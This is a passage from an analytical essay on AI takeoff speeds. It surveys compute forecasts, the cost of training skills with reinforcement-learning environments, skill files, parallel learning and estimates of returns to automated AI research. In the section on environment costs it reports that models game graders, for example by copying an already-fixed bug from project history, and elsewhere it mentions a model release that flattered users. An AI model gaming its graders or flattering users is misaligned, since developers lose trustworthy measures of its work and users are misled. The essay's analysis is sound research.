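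The results depend heavily on the factor of 10,000, which Davidson could only estimate roughly. Comparing people with chimpanzees gives one reason to think the true gap is smaller. Human brains have about three times as many synapses, and training a neural network three times as large takes about ten times as much computing. If chimpanzees couldn't learn even a fifth of people's cognitive tasks, a tenfold increase in computing might be enough to take AI from a fifth of those tasks to all of them. The tasks within a job also depend on one another, so automating a fifth of a job may be almost as hard as automating all of it.

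The main reason to think the gap is larger, and one that fits the many-skills picture, is that AI may be far better suited to some tasks than to others. Most people in 1700 worked in farming, and Davidson suggests that machines may since have taken over more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks people did then, using methods that bring us nowhere near automating the rest. AI could likewise do 20 percent of today's tasks long before it can do all of them. Davidson concedes that much of the evidence for a small gap, including the chimpanzee comparison, treats intelligence as a single quantity. His own model does too. He put the probability of a takeoff longer than five years at about 40 percent, largely for this reason.

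I find this the most important weakness for a gradualist to press, though it isn't decisive.

A few very hard skills would lengthen the end of the takeoff, but by then AI would be doing most of the research needed to acquire them.

### What later work changed

Davidson's original model assumed that effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. *Takeoff speeds update*, which reran the model with data up to late 2024, used Epoch AI's estimates of about twelvefold a year. At a constant 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would take about ten years to grow 10,000-fold, but at twelvefold it would take less than four. The rerun also assumed that AI could already do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, which lowered the estimated training requirement to about 2 × 10³². Together these changes moved the projected date of full automation from about 2040 to about 2030.

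The brain comparison held up less well than the general approach. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, judged that Cotra's premises were impressively accurate but her conclusion was about twenty years too late. Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) still focuses on computing power but adds a fuller account of the economy, including how much people choose to invest and what it costs to adjust to rapid change.

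Other forecasters used direct evidence about AI instead of comparisons with the brain. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) extrapolates from time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The forecasting model also separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and learn from experiments. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after AI that can replace a developer's whole coding staff, and a 60 percent chance that it would arrive less than three years after. These odds are roughly in line with Davidson's, though the two forecasts use different start and end points. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on when powerful AI would arrive, because so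 few people have studied takeoff.

In August 2026 the same group found a practical example of Ord's minimum round. Their earlier model let new algorithms improve AI without counting the time needed to retrain it. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that including this time made very fast takeoffs less likely. One forecaster also set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for unforeseen delays.

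All these forecasts rest on assumptions about whether AI will acquire skills at a rising rate, which arithmetic can't settle. In the 10,000-skill example, the doubling is assumed from the start. Davidson's model derives its acceleration from estimates of how spending and automation affect research, and those estimates could be wrong. A developer that adds 500 skills a year could add more by teaching each one with fewer resources or by teaching more of them at the same time. If it can do neither, teaching all 10,000 will still take twenty years.

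## How could AI systems acquire thousands of skills cheaply and in parallel?

Developers don't need an automated researcher to teach a model skills more cheaply or to teach it many at once. How far they can go with either depends on how a model acquires a skill.

### How a model gets a new skill

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, which gives it some ability at most things people write about. Suppose a developer then wants its model to be good at making pivot tables, which summarize long spreadsheets.

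The developer could start by collecting demonstrations, which are step-by-step records of a person or a stronger model making pivot tables correctly. It could then adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model produces, to make those steps more likely.

The developer could also let the model practise through reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or buy the materials for this practice for a 2026 Epoch AI article. Practice requires an environment, such as a working copy of Excel, and a set of tasks. Each task has an instruction, such as "show revenue by region", and a grader, which may be a program that compares the result with a correct one. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the steps in its better attempts more likely. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the scores don't show which steps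 were good. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model already gets right at least 2 or 3 percent of the time.

A model can sometimes gain a skill from written instructions, without any change to its weights. Somebody who knows the job writes a skill file (developers just call it a "skill") explaining how to do it, perhaps with scripts and templates, and the model opens the file when a task calls for it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skill files in community collections and tested expert-written ones on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics, probably because models already had more of the relevant know-how in mathematics.

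All this looks much like the piecemeal work Hanson and Lambert describe, because somebody has to decide that pivot tables matter and then produce the records, the tasks or the file.

### What one more skill costs

Most practice tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, according to the people Barber and Denain interviewed. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, though one copy may support hundreds of tasks. One company in the business estimates that the computing power for training costs about $2,400 more per task.

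At these prices, if a typical skill needs a $100,000 environment, 300 tasks at $1,000 each and $720,000 of computing power, it would cost roughly $1.12 million, and 10,000 skills would cost $11.2 billion. OpenAI's projected spending on computing power for research and development in 2026 is about $19 billion. The figure of 300 tasks is a guess, and some skills would need far more, but the largest developers seem able to afford thousands of skills.

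Money may be less of a constraint than the number of people available to make the tasks. Models find ways to get a high score without doing the work. A model asked to fix a bug might search the project's history for a later version where somebody has already fixed it. Making a grader resistant to such tricks takes many rounds of checking, and interviewees said that maintaining quality while producing more tasks was the main bottleneck. One complained that many environments are buggy imitations of websites and teach models nothing useful. If people must do all the task-making and checking, the supply of that labor probably grows slowly, as the argument for a slow takeoff requires.

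During 2026, AI systems took over much of the work of building environments and tasks. In *MintAct* (2026), a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software) builds environments and tasks for each ability the developers want, and revises them until the tasks are solvable. In *Tev* (2026), coding agents write a generator, people review its code, and the generator can then produce any number of environments. The median environment takes 30 seconds to produce on an ordinary processor, while a task made by hand takes an expert hours.

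Other projects report their usage in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The methods compared in *Envs-FORGE* (2026) used between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 environments that passed their checks. At $10 per million tokens, each environment would cost about 25 cents. In *CrossEnv* (2026), 100 environments yielded 51,566 candidate tasks. Construction took an average of about 4,000 tokens per task, not counting the tokens for writing out the tasks in full and deciding which to accept. Comparing these environments with hand-made ones exaggerates the saving, because a 25-cent exercise is a different product from a $300,000 copy of Slack.

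Even if environments and tasks were free, the $1.12 million estimate above would fall by only about a third, because most of it is for computing power. The saving in calendar time could be much larger, since a developer wouldn't have to hire and supervise thousands of task writers.

Cheap environments are useful only if what models learn in them carries over to other tasks. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, tested this in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) by training a model with reinforcement learning on artificial tasks alone. The model improved substantially on other tasks. The artificial tasks were also hard. On a sample of 50, the model that had helped to create them got 12 percent right, and the best competing model got 62 percent. Models can evidently create problems that they can't yet solve reliably, which matters if they are to keep learning from tasks they create.

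*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that agents that practised in artificial websites did better on outside tests when an automatic process had first inspected and repaired the websites than when they were left raw. Each inspected website took about 18 minutes to prepare. At that rate, preparing 500 websites one after another would take about 150 hours, but many computers can inspect them at once.

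The savings are largest for skills whose results a computer can check. It is easy to check a pivot table's totals but much harder to check whether a lease is well drafted. Even in programming, as one of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out, some solutions that pass the tests are better designed than others. Skills that need slow feedback from the real world are harder still.

### How much one skill helps with the next

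Learning 10,000 skills would take less training if practice at some of them improved others. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this with fairly small models in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They varied the number of environments, tasks and attempts at each task, one at a time. They measured failure as the negative logarithm of the success rate, and fitted curves to how quickly this value approached its floor.

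One test was repairing software in projects that the model hadn't seen in training. For a model with 8 billion weights, the curves imply that doubling the number of environments removes about 24 percent of the remaining gap to the floor. Doubling the number of tasks removes about 15 percent, and doubling the attempts removes only 7 percent. Most of the benefit of extra environments came from different "worlds", such as a different project or app, rather than changes to the tools within one.

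So practice on some projects helps with others, but the returns diminish. Halving the gap would take about six times as many environments. That would be a serious obstacle if each environment cost $20,000, but a much smaller one if a generator can make each in 30 seconds.

Transfer can also reach across kinds of work. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer responds to an agent's actions. In one experiment, training only on records of typed commands raised the model's score by 14.2 points on such commands, 11.5 on software engineering, 11.8 on web search and 5.0 on the use of other software tools. This is evidence that knowledge of how computers behave carries over, though predicting a response isn't the same as doing the job.

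Results are less impressive in tests of agents doing the job. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that practised in one environment usually improved in others too, but they did much better in the one they had practised in, and some got worse elsewhere. One founder who makes such tasks described a similar limit to Barber and Denain, saying that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities.

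*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) gives a reason to expect less transfer in future. According to the essay, developers trained each system for a particular task before about 2019. From 2019 to 2023, training on the whole internet improved models at almost everything, whether or not anyone intended it. Developers have since gone back to choosing what to improve, and the abilities that models still lack may be more specialised and less related to each other than those they learned from the internet.

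The essay suggests that developers are concentrating on AI research and neglecting unrelated work, which they can automate quickly afterwards. A teacher or a novelist would then see AI improve more abruptly than an AI researcher would. This is a prediction, but it shows how AI could lack many unrelated skills for years and then acquire them quickly.

### Can models write their own skill files?

Experts wrote the files that raised pass rates in *SkillsBench*. If models could write equally good ones, adding a skill might cost almost nothing. Li and colleagues had three AI systems write their own files, and all three scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they had with no files. Some never opened the files they had written. Others spent so much effort writing files that they had too little left for the task, or followed instructions that were stated confidently but wrong.

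Rewriting expert files doesn't help if nothing tests the result. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, asked six models to improve such files repeatedly without giving them any tasks to try. After thirty rounds, the average pass rate had fallen by 14.6 points, with nearly half of the loss in the first round.

The results are very different with a test. In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let three AI systems revise their own files up to five times. After each failed attempt, the system received a record of which instructions it had followed and which it had ignored. This distinction matters because a wrong instruction needs correcting, while an ignored one may only need clearer wording. The systems solved between 71 and 90 of 207 tasks with their first files, and between 134 and 146 with revision.

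Some of that improvement was luck, because revision stopped at the first success and each revision gave the system another chance to succeed. To check for this, Tan and colleagues took 52 tasks that one of the systems had failed at first and ran each three more times with the finished files. The system solved an average of 22 tasks per run with the finished files and 7 with the original files, so most of the improvement on those tasks seems to be real.

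But the systems revised each skill file on the same task they then used it for, so the experiment resembles debugging a program more than learning a general skill. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, kept some tasks back for testing. Of 21 skill files that had improved results on the practice tasks, 5 kept the whole gain on new tasks of the same kind, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. A typical fault was to turn a fix for one task into a rule for all of them. One file had an instruction to create a summary file when the task required it, and a revision removed that condition. The success rate then rose by 5 points on the practice tasks and fell by 5 points on the new ones.

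Piao and colleagues then tried keeping only a general guide to writing skill files. For each new task, the model used the guide to write a new file, then threw it away. This beat the best existing method on all six of their tests, by 4.3 to 22.5 points, although the model could also check its work and try once more, which the other methods didn't allow. A system that works this way relies on a general skill of preparing for tasks, so nobody has to list all the skills in advance. Hanson doubted that there was much general skill of roughly this kind.

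Models can therefore write useful skill files in 2026, mainly where an external check shows whether a file works. Graders and tests are scarcer than instructions. A developer that can produce reliable graders automatically could probably produce skills automatically too.

### One training, many copies

A radiologist can't transfer her skill at reading X-rays to a colleague, who has to spend years learning it too. If a job takes 2,000 hours to learn, a million people need two billion hours to learn it. An AI developer pays for the training once, because the skill is stored in the model's weights, which are a computer file, and every copy of the file has it. A skill that cost $1.12 million to add costs about a dollar per copy if a million copies use it. Skill files are even easier to share, because a developer can give one to a different model.

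How many copies can run at once depends on computing power. If a developer's computers can produce T tokens a day, and an AI system needs t tokens to do what a person does in a working day, the developer has the equivalent of T/t workers. Doubling the number of chips would double the number of workers, as would halving the computing power needed for the same work.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, used this method to estimate how many AI researchers one developer could run. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10¹³ tokens a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and the paper counted this as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily capacity by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. The estimate could be off by about ten times in either direction, which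 gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The paper therefore refers to "at least millions" of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading developers now employ.

The estimate is for AI systems that can do research as well as experts, and it assumes that they will cost about as much to run as today's models. If they cost a hundred times as much, the estimate falls from 20 million to 200,000. It also assumes that the developer devotes all its capacity for running models to these systems, leaving none for customers. And 500,000 tokens is what models wrote in the time available, which may not be enough to complete an expert's day of work. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, one developer would still have 20,000 extra researchers.

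A reply to Lambert's *State of play of AI progress* repeats a similar figure from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a fifth of a developer's computing power runs 200,000 copies at 40 times human speed, equivalent to about 8 million workers. A developer may be able to choose between many copies at ordinary speed and fewer faster ones, which are better for work that has to happen in order. If a job consists of forty consecutive steps that each take a person a day, 8 million people still need forty days, but one copy at 40 times human speed needs a single day.

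### Why separate skills are easier to learn in parallel

If 10,000 skills remain and each takes one copy two weeks of practice, the time needed to learn them all depends on how many copies can practise at once and how much the skills build on each other.

| Copies practising at once | No skill depends on another | Ten levels of 1,000 skills, each level needing the one before | A single chain, each skill needing the one before |
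|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 years | 385 years | 385 years |
| 100 | 3.8 years | 3.8 years | 385 years |
| 10,000 | 2 weeks | 20 weeks | 385 years |

If the skills have nothing to do with one another, 10,000 copies can learn all of them in two weeks. This is a problem for gradualists who argue that skills are too different to speed each other up. The more different the skills are, the less any copy has to wait for what another is learning. For example, one copy can learn to draft leases while another learns to read X-rays.

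Closely related skills may be harder to learn in parallel, but they take less total work because practice at one improves others. Progress would be much slower if skills formed a long chain, with each skill requiring the one before it but not making the next any quicker to learn. To infer a slow takeoff from the structure of skills, a gradualist would have to show that skills form something like this chain, not just that they are separate modules.

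But learning in parallel doesn't reduce the total amount of computing. Ten thousand copies practising for two weeks use as much as one copy practising for 385 years, and they need it all within those two weeks. At the earlier estimate of $720,000 per skill, a developer that put all of its research computing, $19 billion a year, into practice could cover about 26,000 skills a year. At that rate, 10,000 skills would take nearly five months rather than two weeks. Computing power would then limit the speed of learning, and the number of skills would matter mainly because it determines how much computing the developer has to buy.

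The table also understates how much skills depend on one another, since some can't be learned until others have been. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended mixing in tasks that a model can't do at all yet, because they become learnable after it has practised easier ones. He and his colleagues found that extra tasks brought almost no benefit until a model had practised in enough different environments. Developers can avoid wasted practice by putting tasks in a sensible order, although this doesn't remove the dependence. Software can do part of the ordering. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a system with 400 environments that raises the difficulty whenever a model gets more than 90 percent right.

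Nobody knows how many levels the remaining skills have, but ten would still allow a fast takeoff in this example. General training on text has already covered some of the lowest levels, such as reading, arithmetic and basic programming, which everything else draws on. Most of what remains probably consists of many short branches, since professions tend to share their foundations and then divide, but a few long chains could delay the skills at their ends.

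### Patel's argument about pooling

So far the developer decides what its model should learn. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks this is a poor substitute for learning on the job, and calls the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck. A new employee picks up the habits of a workplace, notices mistakes and improves for months. A model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, so a model that makes a mistake one day repeats it the next unless somebody saves the lesson.

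Patel developed the criticism in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Patel argues that people do a hundred things every day that require judgement and knowledge of their situation, and that these differ between people and from day to day, so no fixed set of skills could automate even one job. Developers were paying companies to teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel says this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, human-level AI isn't close.

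But Patel expects the effects to be dramatic once models can learn this way. People who learn different jobs can share only a little of what they know, whereas copies of an AI could work in every job in the economy and combine what they learned. One AI would in effect learn every job at once. Patel thinks such a system might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, even without further improvements to its algorithms. In the December essay, Patel expects that within a decade or two there will be billions of minds on a server that can "copy and merge all their learnings".

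This is a many-skills route to a fast takeoff. The AI learns every job bit by bit from experience, without needing any leap of insight. The process depends on a single advance, continual learning, but Patel doesn't expect that to arrive all at once either, because companies have a reason to release early, partial versions.

Patel also expects diminishing returns from adding copies. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. This matters less when the copies are spread over thousands of different jobs, because more of what each copy learns is new to the rest.

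Partial versions of what Patel describes existed by late 2026. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trains models on sequences of tasks so that they get better at applying what they learned in earlier tasks to later ones. The models also improved in some kinds of environments they hadn't trained in. A model can get a similar effect by revising skill files after each attempt. None of these systems keeps improving for months as an employee would, and the weights still don't change during the work.

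### Damage to old skills

Pooling is harder than copying because new training changes the same weights that hold a model's old skills. A model that practises only spreadsheets for long enough may get worse at law. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* reports that agents trained in one environment and then in another also lost some of what they had learned in the first.

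Developers can limit forgetting when they prepare a new model by mixing old training material with the new, testing old abilities before release, and sometimes merging several trained versions into one. This is easy to get wrong. Lambert's *State of play of AI progress* gives the example of a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in 2025, which flattered its users too much. Still, these methods have let models gain a great many skills in a few years while keeping most of the old ones, so forgetting is manageable when developers can spend weeks on each new version.

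Lambert wrote in 2025 that changing a model's weights while people are using it was still an unsolved problem, though he was confident that the industry would solve it. He was more concerned that a model that changed continually would leave no time for the usual safety training. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic about the technical side. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls forgetting "totally curable" and describes a method that he and others have worked on. He has also co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning. For Patel's scenario to be possible, the method would have to work in the largest models.

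Skill files avoid forgetting because they don't change the model's weights. A smaller problem is that they can give a model too many instructions to follow. In *SkillsBench*, sets of at most three modules worked better than larger or exhaustive ones. A library of 10,000 files would therefore need a good way to pick the few that matter for each task.

### Combining what copies learn

Suppose one copy of a model learns tax law and another learns to plan bus routes, so their weights now differ. Averaging the two sets of weights may produce a model that is good at both, but it may also damage both skills, because the copies could have changed the same weights in opposite directions. Merging thousands of copies creates many more chances for such conflicts.

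A safer method is to have each copy record what it did and which attempts succeeded, then train one model on all of the records. Developers already do a version of this. Barber and Denain report that successful attempts from practice environments become training examples for later models. Every copy benefits from what the others learned, but only when the next version comes out, so experience is pooled every few weeks or months rather than continually. Companies may also be unwilling to let a developer collect records of their confidential work.

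Skill files allow faster pooling, with mixed results so far. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), AI agents controlling robots could choose up to three skill files, including some from other tasks. Three of the four agents had first-try success rates 5 to 12.5 percentage points higher than when they had only the file for the task itself. When Tan and colleagues gave two other models the files that GPT-5.5 had revised, they solved 17 and 18 of 52 tasks, compared with 9 each with their own first files. But the two models solved 26 and 22 with files they had revised themselves, so part of what one model learns seems to be specific to it.

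Tan and colleagues also kept a shared library of lessons about diagnosing failures and revising skill files, which is closer to what Patel has in mind. Removing it changed the number of rescued tasks by only one. The library drew on few tasks, and a larger one might do better, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that pooled lessons produce rapid improvement by themselves. As of late 2026, developers can pool skills between versions of a model and share files between copies, but they haven't shown that thousands of copies can continually merge everything they learn.

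### Shared blind spots

A million copies of one model are much less varied than a million people. If ten reviewers each overlook a certain kind of error 30 percent of the time, independently of one another, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. But if the reviewers are copies that miss it in exactly the same cases, all ten will miss it 30 percent of the time, and adding a million more copies won't lower that rate.

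Guo and colleagues found good evidence of such blind spots. They asked each model to write ten skill files on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. They then divided the expert's file into items and checked which ones appeared in the model's ten files. Some items appeared in none, and models tended to delete these same items when they rewrote the expert's file. After thirty rounds of rewriting, 23 percent of them survived, compared with 84 percent of the items that had appeared in all ten.

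Putting the missing items back into the rewritten files recovered most of the lost performance on *SkillsBench*, about twice as much as putting back the other lost items. A model's ten attempts had the same gaps, which included much of what made the expert's file useful.

Copies may become more varied as they work in different jobs, and a developer can have different models check one another. But six models in this study showed the same general pattern, and models trained on much the same text probably share some blind spots. The 2026 work shows less progress on this problem than on any other obstacle to learning in parallel, and extra computing power does little to solve it.

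Information from outside the model does help, whether it comes from a test, an experiment or a person. Guo and colleagues raised pass rates by 4.8 points by marking the parts of an expert's file that the model wouldn't have written itself and asking it to pay attention to them. This works only when an expert has already written down the missing knowledge.

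## Can AI research accelerate while people still do part of it?

If a model learns to write reliable graders, or to work out why a training run failed, its developer can use it to teach every later skill more quickly, including further research skills. By contrast, learning to draft leases probably won't help a model learn to read X-rays much sooner.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 skills left to teach and starts at a rate of 1,000 a year. Five hundred of them are research skills, and each one raises the developer's rate by half a percent. If the developer teaches the research skills last, the whole list takes about 9.7 years. If it teaches them first, its rate rises twelvefold within ten weeks, and the list takes just under a year. The half percent is invented. The actual speedup from research skills depends on how quickly research gets harder and how much of it people still have to do.

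I. J. Good's argument avoids the second difficulty because his machine is already better than people at everything when the explosion begins. A GPT-4-era post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes a feedback loop that begins much earlier. The loop starts once researchers can build the next model a little faster by using the current one for tasks such as fixing bugs. One researcher the author knew had already put off coding for six hours because ChatGPT was down.

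A loop like this can run for years without being strong enough to speed up progress by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the stronger case, in which AI systems are enough to accelerate AI progress without growth in human labour, training computing power or other outside inputs. The definition doesn't require AI to do all of the research. A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software alone, with chips and human staff held fixed.

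### If AI did all of the research

The simplest models leave out the period when people and AI share the work. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, assumes that AI can do every research task and that the number of chips stays the same.

In its main example, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, an AI researcher needs only half as much computing power, so the same chips can run two. Suppose the next halving requires 6 papers and the one after that requires 18. Two researchers take three months to write 6 papers, and four researchers take four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the next two halvings require only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each round then lasts three quarters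 as long as the one before, and infinitely many rounds would fit into eight months.

Research gets harder in both cases. Progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more. The returns to research effort, r, measure this as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the slowing case r is about 0.63, and in the accelerating case it is about 1.7. If the number of papers exactly doubled each time, r would be 1 and growth would stay exponential.

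Progress can be fast even if r is low. Suppose that AI has just taken over all of the research and that its software first doubles in quality after 30 days. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. Even in that case, the five doublings make AI software about 30 times better in under a year. Much of a fast takeoff could happen in that time, so showing that r is below 1 rules out continual acceleration but not fast progress.

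### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any research, because r compares research effort with results, whether the effort comes from people or AI. A very rough method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the workforce. Eth and Davidson report that the typical computer science algorithm, on problems with a lot of data, has become about 28 percent more efficient each year. The numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, which gives an r of around 4. They advise treating this estimate with especially great caution.

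In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made more careful estimates for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) listed two of these alongside estimates from other work, including a study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

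| Field | Estimated by | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Ho and Whitfill's range for reinforcement learning is 0.38 to 2.71. Only their range for language models lies entirely above 1, and it depends on a doubtful measure of effort, a count of papers about language. That count leaves out the people in computer vision whose work contributed a lot to "residual connections", which language models use. If research in the neighbouring fields grew more slowly, including it would lower the growth in effort and raise r.

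Another problem could make these estimates too high. Software improved while computing power was also growing very fast, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from the added computing power. Eth and Davidson put r at about 1 to 4 after allowing for improvements that the efficiency data miss, then lowered this to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. In one adjustment, Ho and Whitfill accounted for the computing power that experiments need, which cut all their estimates by a factor of three, to below 1. The estimates make self-sustaining acceleration plausible, but they are too rough to show whether r is above or below 1.

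### How soon would progress be ten times faster?

Chan and colleagues worked out what Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would mean in calendar time. They let A stand for the quality of AI software and assumed that

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ describes how much progress speeds up with extra research labour, and β describes how much harder research gets as software improves. Acceleration requires λ > β, or equivalently r = λ/β > 1.

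The average estimates across the three fields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with how quickly better software has recently cut the computing power needed for training. Nine doublings then take about 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

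This calculation starts from full automation and assumes that r stays the same, that shortages of computing power and data don't slow progress, and that software twice as good does the work of twice as many researchers. It may be too cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace even though the developer would have millions of AI researchers. Eth and Davidson guess that under full automation, software might at first get twice as good every month or two.

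The value of λ is the hardest part to believe. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although large groups usually get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number separately, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them. With r unchanged, the same calculation has progress becoming ten times faster after about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5. Two people who agree on r could therefore differ by more than two years about when progress reaches that pace.

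### Duplicated effort

Extra researchers add less when they duplicate others' work. If two teams independently test the same idea, the second usually adds only a little confidence in the result. With λ at 0.5, quadrupling research labour would only double the pace of progress.

The economist Phil Trammell thinks the usual models overstate how much adding researchers speeds up progress, even with λ below 1. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity*, Trammell points out that in these models, each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Real projects have to divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. A developer with a thousand researchers may find plenty of separate tasks for a thousand more, but one with 20 million may have few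 left that don't depend on another team's unfinished work.

Ho and Whitfill similarly point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, would have to wait for experiments to finish. A standard model instead implies that they would make infinite progress almost immediately.

Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, though probably a later one. That seems reasonable, because a developer could gain a great deal from the first few doublings of its workforce, even though limits on dividing up the work make the last million researchers much less valuable than the first thousand.

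Researchers also use up the easiest improvements. Developers can remove duplicated text from a training dataset only once, and they have already corrected a costly mistake in how they balanced model size against the amount of data. Economists have found the same pattern in computer chips, farming and drug development, where steady progress has required more and more researchers. Whether AI research can accelerate depends on whether better software can do the work of those additional researchers soon enough.

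### When AI can do only some of the tasks

All the models so far treat research labour as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. As Tadepalli notes, this implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks, some of which AI can't do at all, and gives AI two ways to improve.

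Better AI can speed up AI research in two ways. It can raise the automated share, which is the fraction of research tasks that AI can perform, or it can raise efficiency, which is the research output a developer gets from each unit of computing power on tasks AI can already do. A model that can plan experiments when earlier models couldn't raises the automated share. A model that writes better code with the same computing power raises efficiency, even though most people would call that a gain in capability.

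How much the human tasks hold research back depends on the substitution elasticity, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. A team short of good ideas may partly compensate by running more experiments on the ideas it has. At an elasticity of zero it can't, because research needs the tasks in fixed proportions. Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61, a value from Epoch AI's GATE model of the economy.

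The table shows how much research a developer could produce with that elasticity if it divided people and AI among the tasks optimally. Both AI labour and research output are in units of what the human staff could do alone.

| AI labour | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
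| Unlimited | 5.9 | about 370 | about 134,000 |

The first column shows what happens if AI gets cheaper to run but doesn't learn any new tasks. With half of the tasks automated, the first ten units of AI labour make research more than four times as productive, but even an unlimited amount can't make it six times as productive, because research still depends on people to do the other half.

In the second row, by contrast, a developer with ten units of AI labour gains a lot when the automated share goes from 50 to 90 percent, but nothing noticeable when it goes from 90 to 99 percent, because it has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

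The bottom row comes from Tadepalli's formula for the most research possible when AI labour is unlimited:

ceiling = L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

L is the research the human staff would produce alone, and a is the automated share. With σ at 0.61, the exponent is about −2.56, so the ceiling is about 6 times L at 50 percent automation and about 370 times L at 90 percent.

With no substitution between tasks, research can become at most 2 times as fast when AI does half the tasks, and 10 times as fast when it does nine tenths. In the first case, people who used to spread their time over every task can concentrate on the half that AI can't do and get through it twice as fast, but extra work on other tasks can't make up for what they don't finish. The tenfold limit still allows a large acceleration while people do a tenth of the kinds of work in the laboratory.

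### The two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration

The table holds AI fixed at various levels. In Tadepalli's full model, research improves AI, and the improvement raises both the automated share and efficiency:

Progress: dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Automated share: a = 1 − A^(−μ)

Efficiency: e = c × A^η

A is the level of AI technology and R is research output. As before, λ allows for duplicated effort and β for research getting harder, while δ and c are constants. The exponent μ describes how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves, and η describes how quickly efficiency rises. The automated share approaches 100 percent but never reaches it.

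Dividing the first equation by A gives the growth rate of AI technology, δ × R^λ × A^(−β). This rate rises only if R^λ grows faster than A^β, so research output must grow fast enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of research.

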